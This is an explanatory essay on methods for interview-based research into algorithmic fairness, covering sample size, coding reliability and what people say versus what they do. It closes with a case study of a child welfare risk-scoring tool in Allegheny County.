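After 12 of their 60 interviews, Guest and colleagues had found 97% of the codes that were most common across the full set, but only 82% of the least common. Missing a few rare codes may do little harm if the aim is to learn what most people in a group worry about. It is a bigger problem in research on fairness, where a complaint may be rare because it comes from a small minority.

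*Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* (2024) adds that researchers may need more interviews when the questions are looser or participants know less about the subject. Both are common in interviews with affected people.

Braun and Clarke (2021), in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, object to using saturation in the kind of analysis they practise. Saturation makes sense if the transcripts already contain the themes, because a researcher could then find them all. Braun and Clarke think that researchers create themes by interpreting what people said, so another reading could always produce something new. They also suspect that many researchers choose a sample size for practical reasons, such as time and money, and later claim saturation because reviewers and editors expect it.

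Sample size still matters, even if their argument is right. Someone who wants a list of the fairness metrics that lenders use can sensibly ask whether the last ten interviews added any. But the objection is strong when researchers want to know what people mean. Braun and Clarke describe a study by Hennink and colleagues in which nine interviews were enough to identify the range of issues. The researchers needed 16 to 24 to fully understand some of the more abstract issues, and never fully understood others. In the Danish hiring study, a few interviews might have been enough to learn that employers value "cultural fit", but it could have taken many more to find out whether they meant getting on with colleagues or resembling them.

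Malterud and colleagues (2016), in *Sample Size in Qualitative Interview Studies*, propose a different standard, information power. A study needs fewer participants when they provide more relevant information. Information power depends on the study's aim, how closely the participants' experience matches that aim, how much established theory the researchers can use, the quality of the conversations, and the method of analysis.

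Judged by information power, Washington's sample of 12 parents looks stronger than it would by size alone, because the interviews concerned one city's risk model, all the parents had been affected by it, and each took part several times. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed more than twice as many people, but about projects in 23 countries, so they had much less information about any one setting. Information power is a sensible way to plan a study, but it doesn't specify how many people to interview, and a researcher could claim it after the fact as easily as saturation.

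### The chance of missing a view

Probability gives a number, if one is willing to make some strong assumptions. Suppose that a share $p$ of a large population holds a view, that researchers choose $n$ people at random, and that everyone who holds the view mentions it. The chance that one person doesn't hold it is $1-p$, and the chance that none of them do is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of hearing the view at least once is therefore

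$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 people, and both Holstein and colleagues and Black and colleagues interviewed 35. With random samples of those sizes, the chances would be:

| Share of people who hold the view | 11 interviews | 35 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 51% |

A small random sample would almost certainly include someone with a common view, but 35 interviews would have just over a 50% chance of including someone with a view held by one person in 50. Researchers would need 149 interviews to raise that chance to 95%.

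Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, used this kind of reasoning to build a planning tool. They had found that existing guidelines ranged from about two participants to more than 400. Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, rejected the tool because they thought it relied on a quantitative logic that doesn't suit exploratory research. They also feared that funders and editors would use it to judge other people's studies. The calculation is still a useful check for a view that a researcher could recognise as soon as someone stated it, such as "lenders should never use postcodes". The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes participants are chosen at random, which isn't true when researchers recruit through contacts and colleagues.

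Colleagues tend to think alike, so interviewing several people at one company is likely to uncover fewer views than interviewing people at different companies. The 35 people whom Holstein and colleagues interviewed came from only ten companies, and six of them worked on the same team. In the extreme case where everyone at a company shares the same view of fairness, interviewing these 35 people is no better than interviewing one person from each company. If a particular view is held at 10% of companies, the chance of hearing it is then 65%, compared with 97.5% if all 35 people came from different companies. Real colleagues disagree more than this, so the chance for such a sample would be somewhere between the two.

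People with certain views may also be less willing to talk. Suppose 10% of lenders' lawyers think fairness testing is a waste of time, and they are a fifth as likely as other lawyers to accept an invitation. They will make up only about 2% of those who accept, and the chance of hearing from at least one of them in 35 interviews drops to about 54%. If they always refuse, doing more interviews won't reach them.

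Participants may not mention everything they think. Guest and colleagues point out that not mentioning something in an interview doesn't show that it is absent or unimportant to the person.

Choosing people deliberately can also improve the odds of hearing different views. If researchers suspect that small lenders see things differently, they can recruit three of them, which is far more efficient than hoping that a few turn up in a random sample. Snowball sampling can help in the same way when people who share an unusual experience know one another. But researchers can only look for differences they have already thought of, and participants usually refer them to people like themselves.

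Black and colleagues observe that studies of practitioners have begun to report overlapping findings. Researchers may have now heard most of what practitioners have to say, or they may keep interviewing similar people at similar companies.

### Do interview findings need a survey?

Holstein and colleagues used a survey to check how far their interview findings applied, but the survey also relied on snowball sampling. They sent it to contacts at more than 40 companies, who could pass it on, and advertised it on social media and in online groups for people interested in machine learning. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation or who ignored it, so the survey has much the same weakness as the interviews. The answer options also came mostly from the interviews, so a concern that no interviewee had raised would appear only if someone typed it into a comment box.

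A survey can reliably extend interview findings to a wider population only if the researchers know which population they are sampling and can deal with refusals. That is difficult with technology workers but possible with some other groups. For example, a hiring agency could survey a random sample of its registered job seekers and send reminders to those who didn't answer.

The other position is that interviews don't need to imitate surveys. *How many cases do I need?* (Small, 2009) distinguishes the logic of samples from the logic of cases. Under the logic of cases, a researcher treats each interview as a case to explain and uses what it reveals to decide whom to interview next. The aim is to discover how something works or what it means to people, and under what conditions, without estimating how common it is.

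One detailed interview with the bank lawyer who accepted gaps in lending that matched past default rates is enough to show that a lender can reason this way, and what evidence it would accept. The next step would be to interview a lender for which this explanation might fail, such as a new one with no record of past defaults. If that lender also accepted gaps between groups, it would have to justify them in some other way.

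Black and colleagues argue that lenders test for fairness mainly because regulators inspect them. The best test of this explanation would be to interview lenders that regulators rarely inspect. If small lenders are inspected less often, leaving them out made the sample unrepresentative and also removed the comparison that could have challenged the explanation. The vendor's account of insurers provides some of that comparison, but only at second hand.

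Many papers report that "most participants" said something, which sounds like an estimate of how common the view is. In the study by Boufaied and colleagues, 16 of the 26 interviewees (62%) gave new features priority over fairness. Even if they had been a random sample of developers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 78%, so the true share could be less than half. The sample wasn't random, so the uncertainty is greater and nobody can calculate it.

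If interview findings need a survey before they can be generalized, "most" describes only those 26 people. By Small's logic, the count matters less than the reasons people gave. One manager explained that fairness got lower priority unless it was an explicit product requirement. That suggests a cause, which the researchers could test by finding teams with such a requirement and checking whether they behaved differently. The count is still somewhat useful, because 16 people on different projects are better evidence of a recurring pattern than 16 on one team.

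A reader can check how much such a claim depends on numbers by replacing "most" with "some". It is still useful to know that some developers put fairness aside unless it is a written requirement, because this suggests what a company might change. But a regulator would learn very little from "some lenders look for fairer models", because the regulator needs to know how many don't.

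## How questions and coding shape the findings

Researchers who interview the same people can reach different findings if they word their questions or sort the answers differently. For example, a regulator who asks how many lenders look for fairer models assumes that the interviewer, the lender and whoever labelled the transcript all understood "look for" the same way, which may not be true.

### Choosing a word for fairness

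Woodruff and colleagues used the term "algorithmic discrimination" with their Californian participants because they had found that people might understand "fairness" too narrowly, as equality rather than justice. Someone who takes fairness to mean equality might call a search engine fair because it shows everyone the same results, even if those results are mugshots.

The researchers concede that the word "discrimination" may have influenced what participants said, and it probably did. Participants quickly connected unfair algorithms with discrimination in their own lives, but the researchers had partly made the connection for them by opening with an exercise about privilege and then calling the problem discrimination. The finding that small gaps between groups didn't bother participants is more reliable, because the word would, if anything, have made them more concerned.

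Another researcher ran into trouble using the word "fairness" while interviewing 25 leaders, data scientists and investors involved with companies that lend through smartphone apps in poorer countries. One interviewee, an American chief executive, knew that women in the company's markets got fewer and smaller loans than men. They were discussing those differences when the researcher asked about fairness, and the question seemed to have "struck a nerve". The chief executive had studied philosophy and found the subject interesting, but had started to avoid it, and complained about "social justice warriors" who wanted lenders to give out loans equally.

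The chief executive seems to have heard "fairness" as a demand for equal loans, which is close to the narrow meaning that Woodruff and colleagues were trying to avoid. The executive's irritation is useful evidence of how the word sounds inside a lending company. But the question may also have sounded like an accusation because it came straight after a discussion of women's loans. A researcher could test this by asking half the interviewees about fairness before bringing up gender and the other half afterwards, though with 25 people only a large difference would be detectable.

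### Questions that supply the answer

Black and colleagues published the questions they prepared for their lending interviews, so readers can look for signs that the questions influenced the findings. The list for lawyers includes several questions about what regulators expect and none about lawsuits. One of the main findings was that lenders worried more about regulators' examinations than about lawsuits. This may well be right, since interviewers could depart from the list and lawyers could bring up lawsuits themselves, but it would be more convincing if the interviewers had planned to ask about both.

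Near the end, the interviewers also planned to ask engineers whether their firm's process seemed "robust and thorough" or "narrow and compliance-based". Neither option fits a firm that does a reasonable but unambitious job, so an engineer there has to pick one anyway or resist the question. Some interviewees did describe fairness work as a show for regulators, and the question could have suggested that description. But one of them spoke of firms wanting "a credible performance" of searching for a fairer model. Nothing like that phrase appears in the list of questions, so it is better evidence than agreement with the interviewer's wording would be.

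### Who is asking

The participants in Woodruff and colleagues' study knew that Google was involved, and they met at a Google site. Google makes every kind of product they discussed, from online adverts to maps.

Participants were speaking on Google's premises, and people tend to be polite to their hosts. One participant said of the offensive search suggestions, "I wouldn't blame Google or anything", reasoning that the software was only counting clicks. The same person might have been harsher elsewhere. The setting therefore makes participants' criticism of technology companies more believable and their excuses for those companies less so.

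The sponsor may also have had the opposite effect, because participants who thought Google might act on their suggestions had good reason to ask for a lot. Most participants did expect companies to fix unfairness even when users had caused it. All five workshops took place under the same conditions, so nobody can tell which effect was larger. Holding some of them at a university would have helped to separate the two effects.

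The researchers were all college-educated European Americans, and most of their participants were Black, Hispanic or low-income. In one workshop, participants guessed that the people who write algorithms were rich white men, and then one asked, "Does that make us racist when we say that?" The question may have been only a joke, but it may also mean that people were watching what they said in front of white researchers.

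Woodruff and colleagues disclose their backgrounds and warn that they may have missed some context. A University of Auckland checklist for judging this kind of research includes such disclosure, and describes it as especially important when researchers write about marginalised groups they don't belong to. Readers can take the disclosure as a reason to be careful, but they can't use it to work out which interpretations are wrong.

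### From transcript to theme

After the interviews, researchers usually have hundreds of pages of transcripts. They attach codes to passages and group the codes into themes. Much can depend on the codes, as shown by this invented passage from someone whose loan application the bank's software refused.

> I don't mind a computer looking at my application. But it said no in two minutes. I've paid my rent on time for nine years and nobody asked about that. My neighbour went into the branch, sat down with someone and explained, and he got his loan.

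Two careful researchers might code it like this:

| Words in the passage | Researcher A's code | Researcher B's code |
|---|---|---|
| "it said no in two minutes" | Too little information considered | Not taken seriously |
| "nobody asked about that" | Relevant evidence left out | No chance to speak |
| "sat down with someone and explained" | Neighbour judged on better evidence | Neighbour got a hearing |
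| **Theme** | **A fair decision is an accurate one** | **A fair decision is one where you are heard** |

Researcher A would advise the bank to include rent payments in its model, while Researcher B would advise it to let applicants talk to someone before rejecting them. The passage supports both readings. The speaker doesn't mind the computer, which favours A's reading, but says the neighbour succeeded by explaining, which favours B's.

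An applicant who complains that a bank's software refused them in two minutes without knowing about their rent may be objecting to the missing evidence or to not being heard. The interviewer could have found out which by asking whether the same quick refusal would have been fair if the software had known about the rent. It is usually too late to ask once the transcript is being coded. The wording of the earlier question also affects the answer. "What did the bank get wrong?" would have drawn out complaints about evidence, while "How did the bank treat you?" would have drawn out complaints about not being heard.

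Researchers normally base a theme on more than one passage, but additional passages don't necessarily correct a misreading. A researcher who has read the first speaker as complaining about evidence is likely to read the next one that way too.

Readers of the paper see even less than the coders did, because Woodruff and colleagues followed common practice and removed filler words and false starts from the quotations they printed. This makes the quotations easier to read but hides hesitation that might have helped a reader decide between two interpretations.

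### Measuring agreement

One way to deal with this is to have two people code the same passages separately and measure how far they agree. Counting agreements isn't enough, because coders with only two codes to choose from will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the share of passages on which the coders agreed, and $p_e$ for the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Then

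$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders label 100 passages as either "accuracy" or "being heard". Each uses each label 50 times, and they agree on 80 passages. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on about half the passages, a quarter as "accuracy" and a quarter as "being heard". Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6, which means the coders achieved 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

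Now suppose that hardly anyone talks about being heard, and each coder uses that label only ten times. The coders can still agree on 80 passages, but kappa is very different:

| | Labels split evenly | One label rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders chose "accuracy" | 40 | 80 |
| Only the first coder chose "accuracy" | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second coder chose "accuracy" | 10 | 10 |
| Both coders chose "being heard" | 40 | 0 |
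| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the right-hand column, the coders never agreed that a passage was about being heard. Kappa reveals this disagreement, which a paper reporting only "80% agreement" would hide.

Kappa is also only an estimate. With 100 passages and evenly split labels, a kappa of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.44 to 0.76.

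### Why some researchers refuse to measure it

Braun and Clarke's reflexive thematic analysis treats coding as interpretation and rejects agreement between coders as a test of it. In *Thematic analysis*, a Social Research Association guide, they describe the researcher's subjectivity as "a resource rather than a threat". They say that fixed codebooks (agreed lists of codes) and multiple independent coders "simply don't make sense" for this kind of work. On their view, two researchers who code an interview differently have each interpreted it, and each should develop that interpretation and show how the interviews support it, rather than have a third person correct them.

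*Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding* acknowledges critics who say that coders cannot reach impartial agreement, particularly when the codes come from the data, but still recommends that researchers seek some outside check on reliability where it suits their method.

Verheyden and colleagues measured agreement between coders in a study of how well people understood a fairness dashboard, using typed answers rather than interviews. Each of the 70 participants answered five feedback questions and wrote three short answers during the tasks, about 560 answers in total. Two researchers coded a tenth of the data and reached a kappa of 0.87, and one researcher then coded the rest. They did the same for the written answers in the test of understanding, which they marked against a scoring guide. Agreement there was lower, at 0.73, measured with a weighted kappa that penalises near misses less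 than large disagreements.

This is good evidence that two people could apply the codes consistently. It doesn't guarantee that the one researcher kept applying them the same way to the other nine tenths, since people get tired or gradually change what they mean by a code. Coding a second sample together at the end would have checked this.

A high kappa does not show that the codes are right, either. Researchers with similar backgrounds may agree because they misread an answer in the same way. If the bank's two coders had both been engineers who build credit models, they might have chosen "accuracy" every time.

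Black and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis for their 38 hours of recordings. After each interview, members of the team met to discuss what it meant and work on a list of codes. One person, usually the lead interviewer, then coded each transcript, and a colleague reviewed the interpretations. The team produced about 1,200 separate codes and gradually grouped them into broader themes. They did not calculate an agreement score because they considered their coding interpretive.

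It helps to have the interviewer do the coding, because they heard the tone of voice and know what vague phrases referred to. A colleague who reviews the coding can catch plain misreadings, but is more likely to accept an interpretation they have seen than to think of it independently, so the review is a weaker check than coding the interviews from scratch. The procedure doesn't show that another team would have found the same themes.

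The study also doesn't fully fit the reflexive school. Under the Auckland checklist, mixing procedures from elsewhere, such as codebooks, into what researchers claim is reflexive analysis counts as a sign of confusion. By that standard the published codebook looks inconsistent, but it is still useful to readers because it shows what the team was looking for. It has entries for testing policies, legal risk, regulators' expectations and financial cost, but none for what a speaker thought fairness was. The study is therefore much better on how lenders test their models than on what they mean by fairness.

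A missing score for agreement between coders matters when a claim rests on a close count. Boufaied and colleagues counted 12 developers who defined fairness by the quality of the data and ten who defined it by the behaviour of the model. If a second coder had moved two people from the larger group to the smaller, the order would have reversed. Readers don't need a score when Black and colleagues quote an engineer who offered Black borrowers' higher observed default risk as one business justification for a gap, because they can follow the reasoning and judge the interpretation themselves.

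### Language models as interviewers and coders

Using a language model to code the transcripts doesn't solve these problems. If a model codes every transcript twice, the two runs may agree almost perfectly because the same model tends to interpret a passage the same way each time. A high kappa between them would therefore mean much less than a high kappa between two people. Comparing the model with human coders is a better test, but only where the humans agree. On the passage about the loan, the model would match either A or B, and neither result would show that it was right.

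Researchers could use a model to interview thousands of people with identically worded questions, but any leading question would then be repeated in every interview. To learn how using a model affects the answers, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a human or model interviewer, then compare what each group disclosed and how often remarks worth pursuing were followed up.

Participants can also use language models. Verheyden and colleagues tracked when people left the study's web page and quickly returned, a rough sign that they might be getting help from AI. If someone pastes in a model's definition of the impact ratio, researchers learn nothing about that person's own understanding. Pasting in an answer is harder to do in a live conversation.

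### What people say and what they do

Good questions and careful coding can establish what someone said. *Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) argues that researchers too often treat such statements as evidence of what the person does. It calls this error the attitudinal fallacy.

Their best-known example comes from the 1930s, when Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple. They made 251 visits to hotels, restaurants and campgrounds and were refused service only once. Six months later LaPiere asked the same businesses whether they would accept a Chinese guest, and only one said yes.

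In a more recent example, closer to algorithmic hiring, Pager and Quillian surveyed employers about a hypothetical Black applicant with a criminal record. Judging by their answers, 61.7% of employers would call such a person back. When men of this description applied for real jobs, 14.7% of employers did.

LaPiere's businesses behaved better than they said they would, and the employers behaved worse. Researchers therefore can't assume that everyone exaggerates their virtue and discount all answers by a standard amount. In some areas what people say is a good guide to what they do, as Jerolmack and Khan accept for voting, but researchers have to show this for the behaviour they are studying.

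The people giving these answers need not be lying. Jerolmack and Khan describe factory workers who overstated how often they went to union meetings. The researcher who had watched them thought they were answering a different question, such as how often they ought to go. A bank's lawyer who is asked how often the bank tests its models could easily do the same.

Interviewees are more reliable on some subjects than on others. A lawyer is unlikely to be wrong about whether the bank has a fair lending department, but an engineer who says that the firm searches thoroughly for fairer models is judging the firm's own work. Checking the engineer's claim would require records of which models the firm tried and which it chose. What practitioners say can differ widely from what they do. Those whom Deng and colleagues observed talked of consulting experts but mostly copied example code.

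Lamont and Swidler (2014) reply in *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* that whether attitudes predict behaviour is too narrow a question. They use interviews to study how people classify one another, what they imagine and hope for, and what lets them think of themselves as good. An observer may never see any of this, and cannot always see why two people act differently in the same situation, for instance because one has a prison record or a family who would help in an emergency.

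Swidler's own interviews, about love, show how to find out what people mean. Swidler asked for examples whenever people spoke in generalities, gave them imaginary cases and challenged their reasoning more aggressively than textbooks recommend. Swidler wanted to discover the range of arguments a person could draw on, without assuming that one of them was the person's true opinion. The same approach might have worked with the chief executive who disliked being asked about fairness. An interviewer could have asked whether the company would lend more to women if they repaid more reliably than men. If the executive said yes, the interviewer could have asked why the company didn't do so.

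Lamont and Swidler admit that interviews have weaknesses. Interviews encourage people to tell a coherent story, so a life can sound more orderly than it was. They also draw attention to individuals and away from institutions. For example, a bank may have stopped testing certain models because of a reorganisation nobody thought much about, and years later its lawyer may explain the decision as a considered policy.

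The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jerolmack and Khan exempt research that makes no claims about behaviour from their criticism, although they warn that others may still cite it as if it did. Their criticism mostly doesn't apply to interviews with affected people, since the researcher wanted a parent's account of what felt unfair. It applies more to interviews with practitioners, because many of the findings concern what teams and lenders actually do.

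Talk can be a kind of action, a point that Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, finds in the replies to Jerolmack and Khan. In lending, when a model has a disparate impact and the lender wants to use it anyway, staff often write a memo for the regulator. One vendor told Black and colleagues that the memo covers the model, its test results, whether the lender found a fairer alternative and, if so, why it didn't use it. A lawyer who justifies a disparity to an interviewer is doing much the same thing as at work. The interview is therefore fairly direct evidence of how lenders justify their models, though not of how hard they looked for fairer ones.

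### Watching as well as asking

Some researchers deal with the problem by watching people use algorithms. For *Algorithms in practice* (2017), Angèle Christin of Stanford University compared newsrooms with criminal courts using ethnography, the long-term observation of people in their ordinary surroundings. In both places, Christin found a gap between how algorithms were supposed to be used and how people used them. Journalists and legal professionals limited the software's influence by stalling, gaming it or openly criticising it. Christin told Stanford News (2017) that technology changes things, but perhaps not always as much as people think.

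Audits and interviews can both miss whether people use a system. Suppose a court's software flags Black defendants too often, but half the judges never look at the scores. An auditor's figures would be correct but would overstate the harm the software does. If an interviewer asked the judges about the scores, those who ignore them might still claim to use them because court policy requires it.

For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) combined observation with interviews. Over two years, one of them observed 80 meetings at a Wisconsin agency about children in its care. At 25 of these, staff planned for new cases, and at the other 55 they discussed how to find a child a permanent home. The researchers then interviewed 20 staff members who regularly attended such meetings, and based the questions on these observations. If someone had complained about a tool in a meeting,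 the interviewer could ask why.

Interviews alone probably wouldn't have worked as well. The staff used several scoring tools that had developed from older questionnaires. They all recognised the questionnaires but didn't think of the automated parts as algorithms, even though those parts regularly frustrated them. If an interviewer had begun by asking whether algorithms made their work less fair, they might have said they didn't use any.

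When the interviewers asked about frustrations instead, people said much more. One tool, CANS, uses 104 questions to assess a child's needs, recommends a level of foster care, and helps set what the state pays foster parents. Sixteen of the 20 said it had harmed their work because it didn't properly account for trauma. The same number said they had to use the placement it recommended, although children were more likely to do well with relatives. CANS also didn't factor in the shortage of foster homes, so it could recommend a placement that didn't exist.

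These findings still rest partly on what people reported. Watching the meetings confirmed that staff struggled with CANS, but showing that children did better with relatives would require following the children. The observer's presence may also have changed what people said, though they would have found that difficult to keep up for 80 meetings.

Observation has its own sampling problem, because the researchers spent two years studying one agency. Most case managers there leave within two years, so the researchers chose more experienced staff to interview. Only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers, who deal directly with families. The researchers also could not watch every decision, because a state department used different software to screen abuse reports before cases reached the agency, and the courts decided whether a child would go home.

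## One child welfare tool studied by interview, audit and experiment

Since August 2016, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which families to investigate. Researchers have interviewed these staff, watched them work, analysed their decisions and examined the software. Two economists have also run a randomised experiment on a similar tool in another county. With these studies together, readers can check what people say about a tool against what it does.

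### How the tool works

When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener gathers information and a supervisor decides whether to "screen in" the family, which opens an investigation, or "screen out" the report, which closes it without one. State law requires the county to investigate alleged abuse and severe neglect, so the score matters only for other reports, where staff have a choice. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) gives neglect, truancy and parents' drug use as examples.

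*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool's first version, which drew on county records of child welfare cases, crime, mental health treatment and welfare benefits. For each child, it predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out, and whether the county would put the child in foster care within two years if staff screened it in. Staff saw one score from 1 to 20 for each report, which was the highest result across both predictions and all the children involved. A foster care score of 18 or more made an investigation mandatory unless a supervisor overrode it. In 2018 the county replaced this version with one that predicts only foster care.

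The screener makes a recommendation before running the tool, and the supervisor then sees the score. Families and their lawyers don't see it, according to Associated Press reporting on the Pulitzer Center's website.

Allegheny County still appears to use the tool. Its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the tool in the present tense in October 2026. The county says there that the score estimates how likely a child is to experience harm within two years, but the model predicts whether the county will remove the child from home. Removal is a proxy for harm, as arrest is for crime, and the staff had a lot to say about the difference between removal and harm.

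### What staff did with the scores

Cheng and colleagues had already asked parents and social work students which fairness metrics they wanted for software like this. In the 2022 study, the researchers looked at what happened when people used it. Using county records of children reported between 2015 and 2018, they compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and no others. In July 2021 they watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work, in sessions of about three hours, and interviewed them.

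The researchers later corrected their figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The corrected rates below cover only reports where staff had a choice.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (points) | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
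| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 1.18 |
| Staff, using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 1.16 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 1.36 |
| Tool alone, mandatory scores only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 | 1.56 |

The tool alone would have produced a gap of 17.9 points, compared with 7.1 for staff using it. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a cutoff of 15 would have meant investigating about 59% of these Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47%. But the tool's gap would still have been larger, at 11.7 points, if the county had investigated only the children with mandatory scores, about 27% of the total.

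Cheng and colleagues accept that a gap in screening rates doesn't prove unfairness. If the Black children in these reports were more often in danger, equal rates would leave some of them unprotected.

The top two rows hardly differ, so on these figures the gap changed little after the tool arrived. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, likewise found only a slight fall in the rate for Black children and a slight rise for white children. But before-and-after comparisons can mislead here because other things changed too, including state law on reporting. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, tried to account for this by comparing the change after the tool arrived with changes in groups it should not have affected. They concluded that the tool did reduce racial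 disparities. Two of the three had helped build it, so it would help if someone else repeated the analysis.

A randomised trial would have been more convincing. Allegheny County decided against one, mainly for practical reasons, according to its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

Some of the difference between 17.9 and 7.1 may also come from a technical fault rather than from staff correcting the tool. Until December 2017, the fault gave staff the wrong scores for some reports. Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores, which is sensible for working out what the tool would have done, but some staff who seem to have disagreed with the tool may have been following a faulty score. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied this fault and suggest that staff used their judgement to counteract such errors, so the problem may be small.

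### How staff explained their decisions

The records show that staff departed from the scores but not why. In the interviews, staff said they treated the score as extra information and allowed for what it missed, including the allegation itself. A screener said the score would not reflect a report even if it said "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". Another described closing an investigation because the parents were providing for their children. An anonymous caller then repeated the complaint, and the tool gave the family another high score.

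Nine of the 13 also thought that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. Private therapy, for example, does not appear in the county's records. The researchers watched one screener handle a report about a family that had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The screener predicted a high score, and the tool gave a 20, the maximum. The screener still wanted to screen the report out, because the child was already in custody and an investigation would have achieved nothing.

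Black families in the county have more contact with these services on average, so staff who allow for this will tend to narrow the racial gap even if they aren't thinking about race. One supervisor said the narrower gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". Five screeners did think about race, because they believed people were too quick to report Black families. One of them was handling a report about a white boy who needed nine root canals, and believed the boy's dentist had failed to report the family because they were white.

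Staff may have come up with these explanations only when asked. The interviewers first showed them figures indicating that staff had narrowed the racial gap, then asked how they worked with the tool to make decisions fair. The interviews also took place about three years after the decisions in the records, and by then the county had replaced the first version of the tool.

The observations are better evidence, because the researchers saw screeners set scores aside in live cases and give their reasons at the time. In one case the score was 11, which the screener considered low, but the report mentioned drug use, young children, truancy and bad teeth. The screener recommended an investigation because of the combination, and said one or two of these problems alone would not have been enough. But the researchers didn't watch enough cases to show how much each reason contributed to the narrowing.

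### A target that staff did not share

Staff also objected to what the tool predicted. Seven said a second report does not necessarily mean a child is in danger. Some people use the hotline to retaliate, and the researchers saw a case in which a divorced couple had reported each other three times. Five staff had doubts about using foster care as a measure. They said some children go into care because they have fallen out with their parents, while others stay at home despite real concerns about abuse. One screener pointed out that an investigation itself makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child.

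Screeners were mostly trying to work out whether a child was safe now, rather than forecast what the county would do over the next two years. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether the parents had a drug problem.

This makes accuracy a doubtful test of their decisions. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. If a screener hears that a child has no food at home and sends an investigator, the investigator may find the family some help. If the child then stays at home and nobody calls again, the screener's good decision counts as a mistake. The more often such help works, the less accurate the staff will look.

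Researchers also can't observe how accurate the tool would have been on its own. When staff screened out a child whom the tool would have screened in, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to foster care. Cheng and colleagues had to judge the tool's choice by what happened without an investigation.

In the tool's defense, its designers wanted staff to consider long-term risk as well as immediate danger, so some of the mismatch was deliberate. Cheng and colleagues also cite research in which children with higher scores on the second version had more injuries that needed hospital treatment. Foster care may therefore be a rough but useful sign of danger. The interviews show that staff were trying to do something different from the tool, but they don't show that staff did it well.

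### When the data changed

In April 2022, shortly before the researchers were due to present the paper, county analysts told them about problems with the data. For example, the variable that identified children was unreliable, and there was a better way to exclude families with open cases, for whom staff had no real choice. The researchers reran all their analyses, and the number of records fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

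| | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap, tool alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap, staff using the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, staff using the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |
| Black children screened in, before and after the tool | 52.5%, then 61.8% | 50.5%, then 50.2% |
| White children screened in, before and after the tool | 41.2%, then 52.8% | 42.7%, then 43.1% |

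In the original paper the tool was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff, but after the correction it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is better. The correction also removed an apparent jump of about ten points in the share of children screened in. The finding on disparity barely changed, with staff reducing the tool's gap by about 11 points in both versions.

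The disparity finding probably held after the correction because it compares racial groups, and the error affected them about equally. The correction cut the staff's screen-in rate by 11.6 points for Black children and 9.7 points for white children, so the difference between the two rates changed by only 1.9 points. The finding would not have held if the error had mainly affected Black children.

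The reversal was serious for the county because accuracy had been one of the main arguments for the tool. Staff had objected to the target in interviews, and their objections did not depend on these records, so they gave good reason to doubt the original accuracy result before anyone found the errors.

### Objections that a smaller gap would not answer

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), by several of the same researchers, examines whether agencies should use such tools at all. It reports on seven online workshops with 35 people, most of whom were parents who had dealt with child welfare agencies, people who worked in the field, or both. Most lived in New York or California, so they discussed predictive tools in general rather than Allegheny's. The researchers worked independently of any agency, whereas Brown and colleagues had worked with one and asked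 people about particular design choices.

Many of the objections were to prediction itself. One parent said that it "makes no sense" to judge whether someone is a fit parent by "past somebody else's history". Another participant, who ran a private agency, interpreted the data differently from the tools' designers, and said that six open cases on a family show six times the agency failed to help. On that view, the records measure the agency's performance, and a model trained on them treats the agency's failures as evidence against the family.

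Others distrusted what an agency would do with a score. One parent had called a domestic violence hotline for help, which led to an investigation and the removal of her child. Someone with that experience may not see a more efficient agency as an improvement. Even if Allegheny County closed its racial gap completely, these people would have no reason to change their minds.

Participants didn't all agree. One official thought that predictive tools could help with daily decisions while larger reforms were under way. Two agency workers wanted to abolish the agencies but keep the tools. More people suggested smaller caseloads, better training or giving the money directly to families. These changes might reduce the number of reports, but someone would still have to decide which remaining reports to investigate. Participants also criticized the checklists that many agencies use to make that decision.

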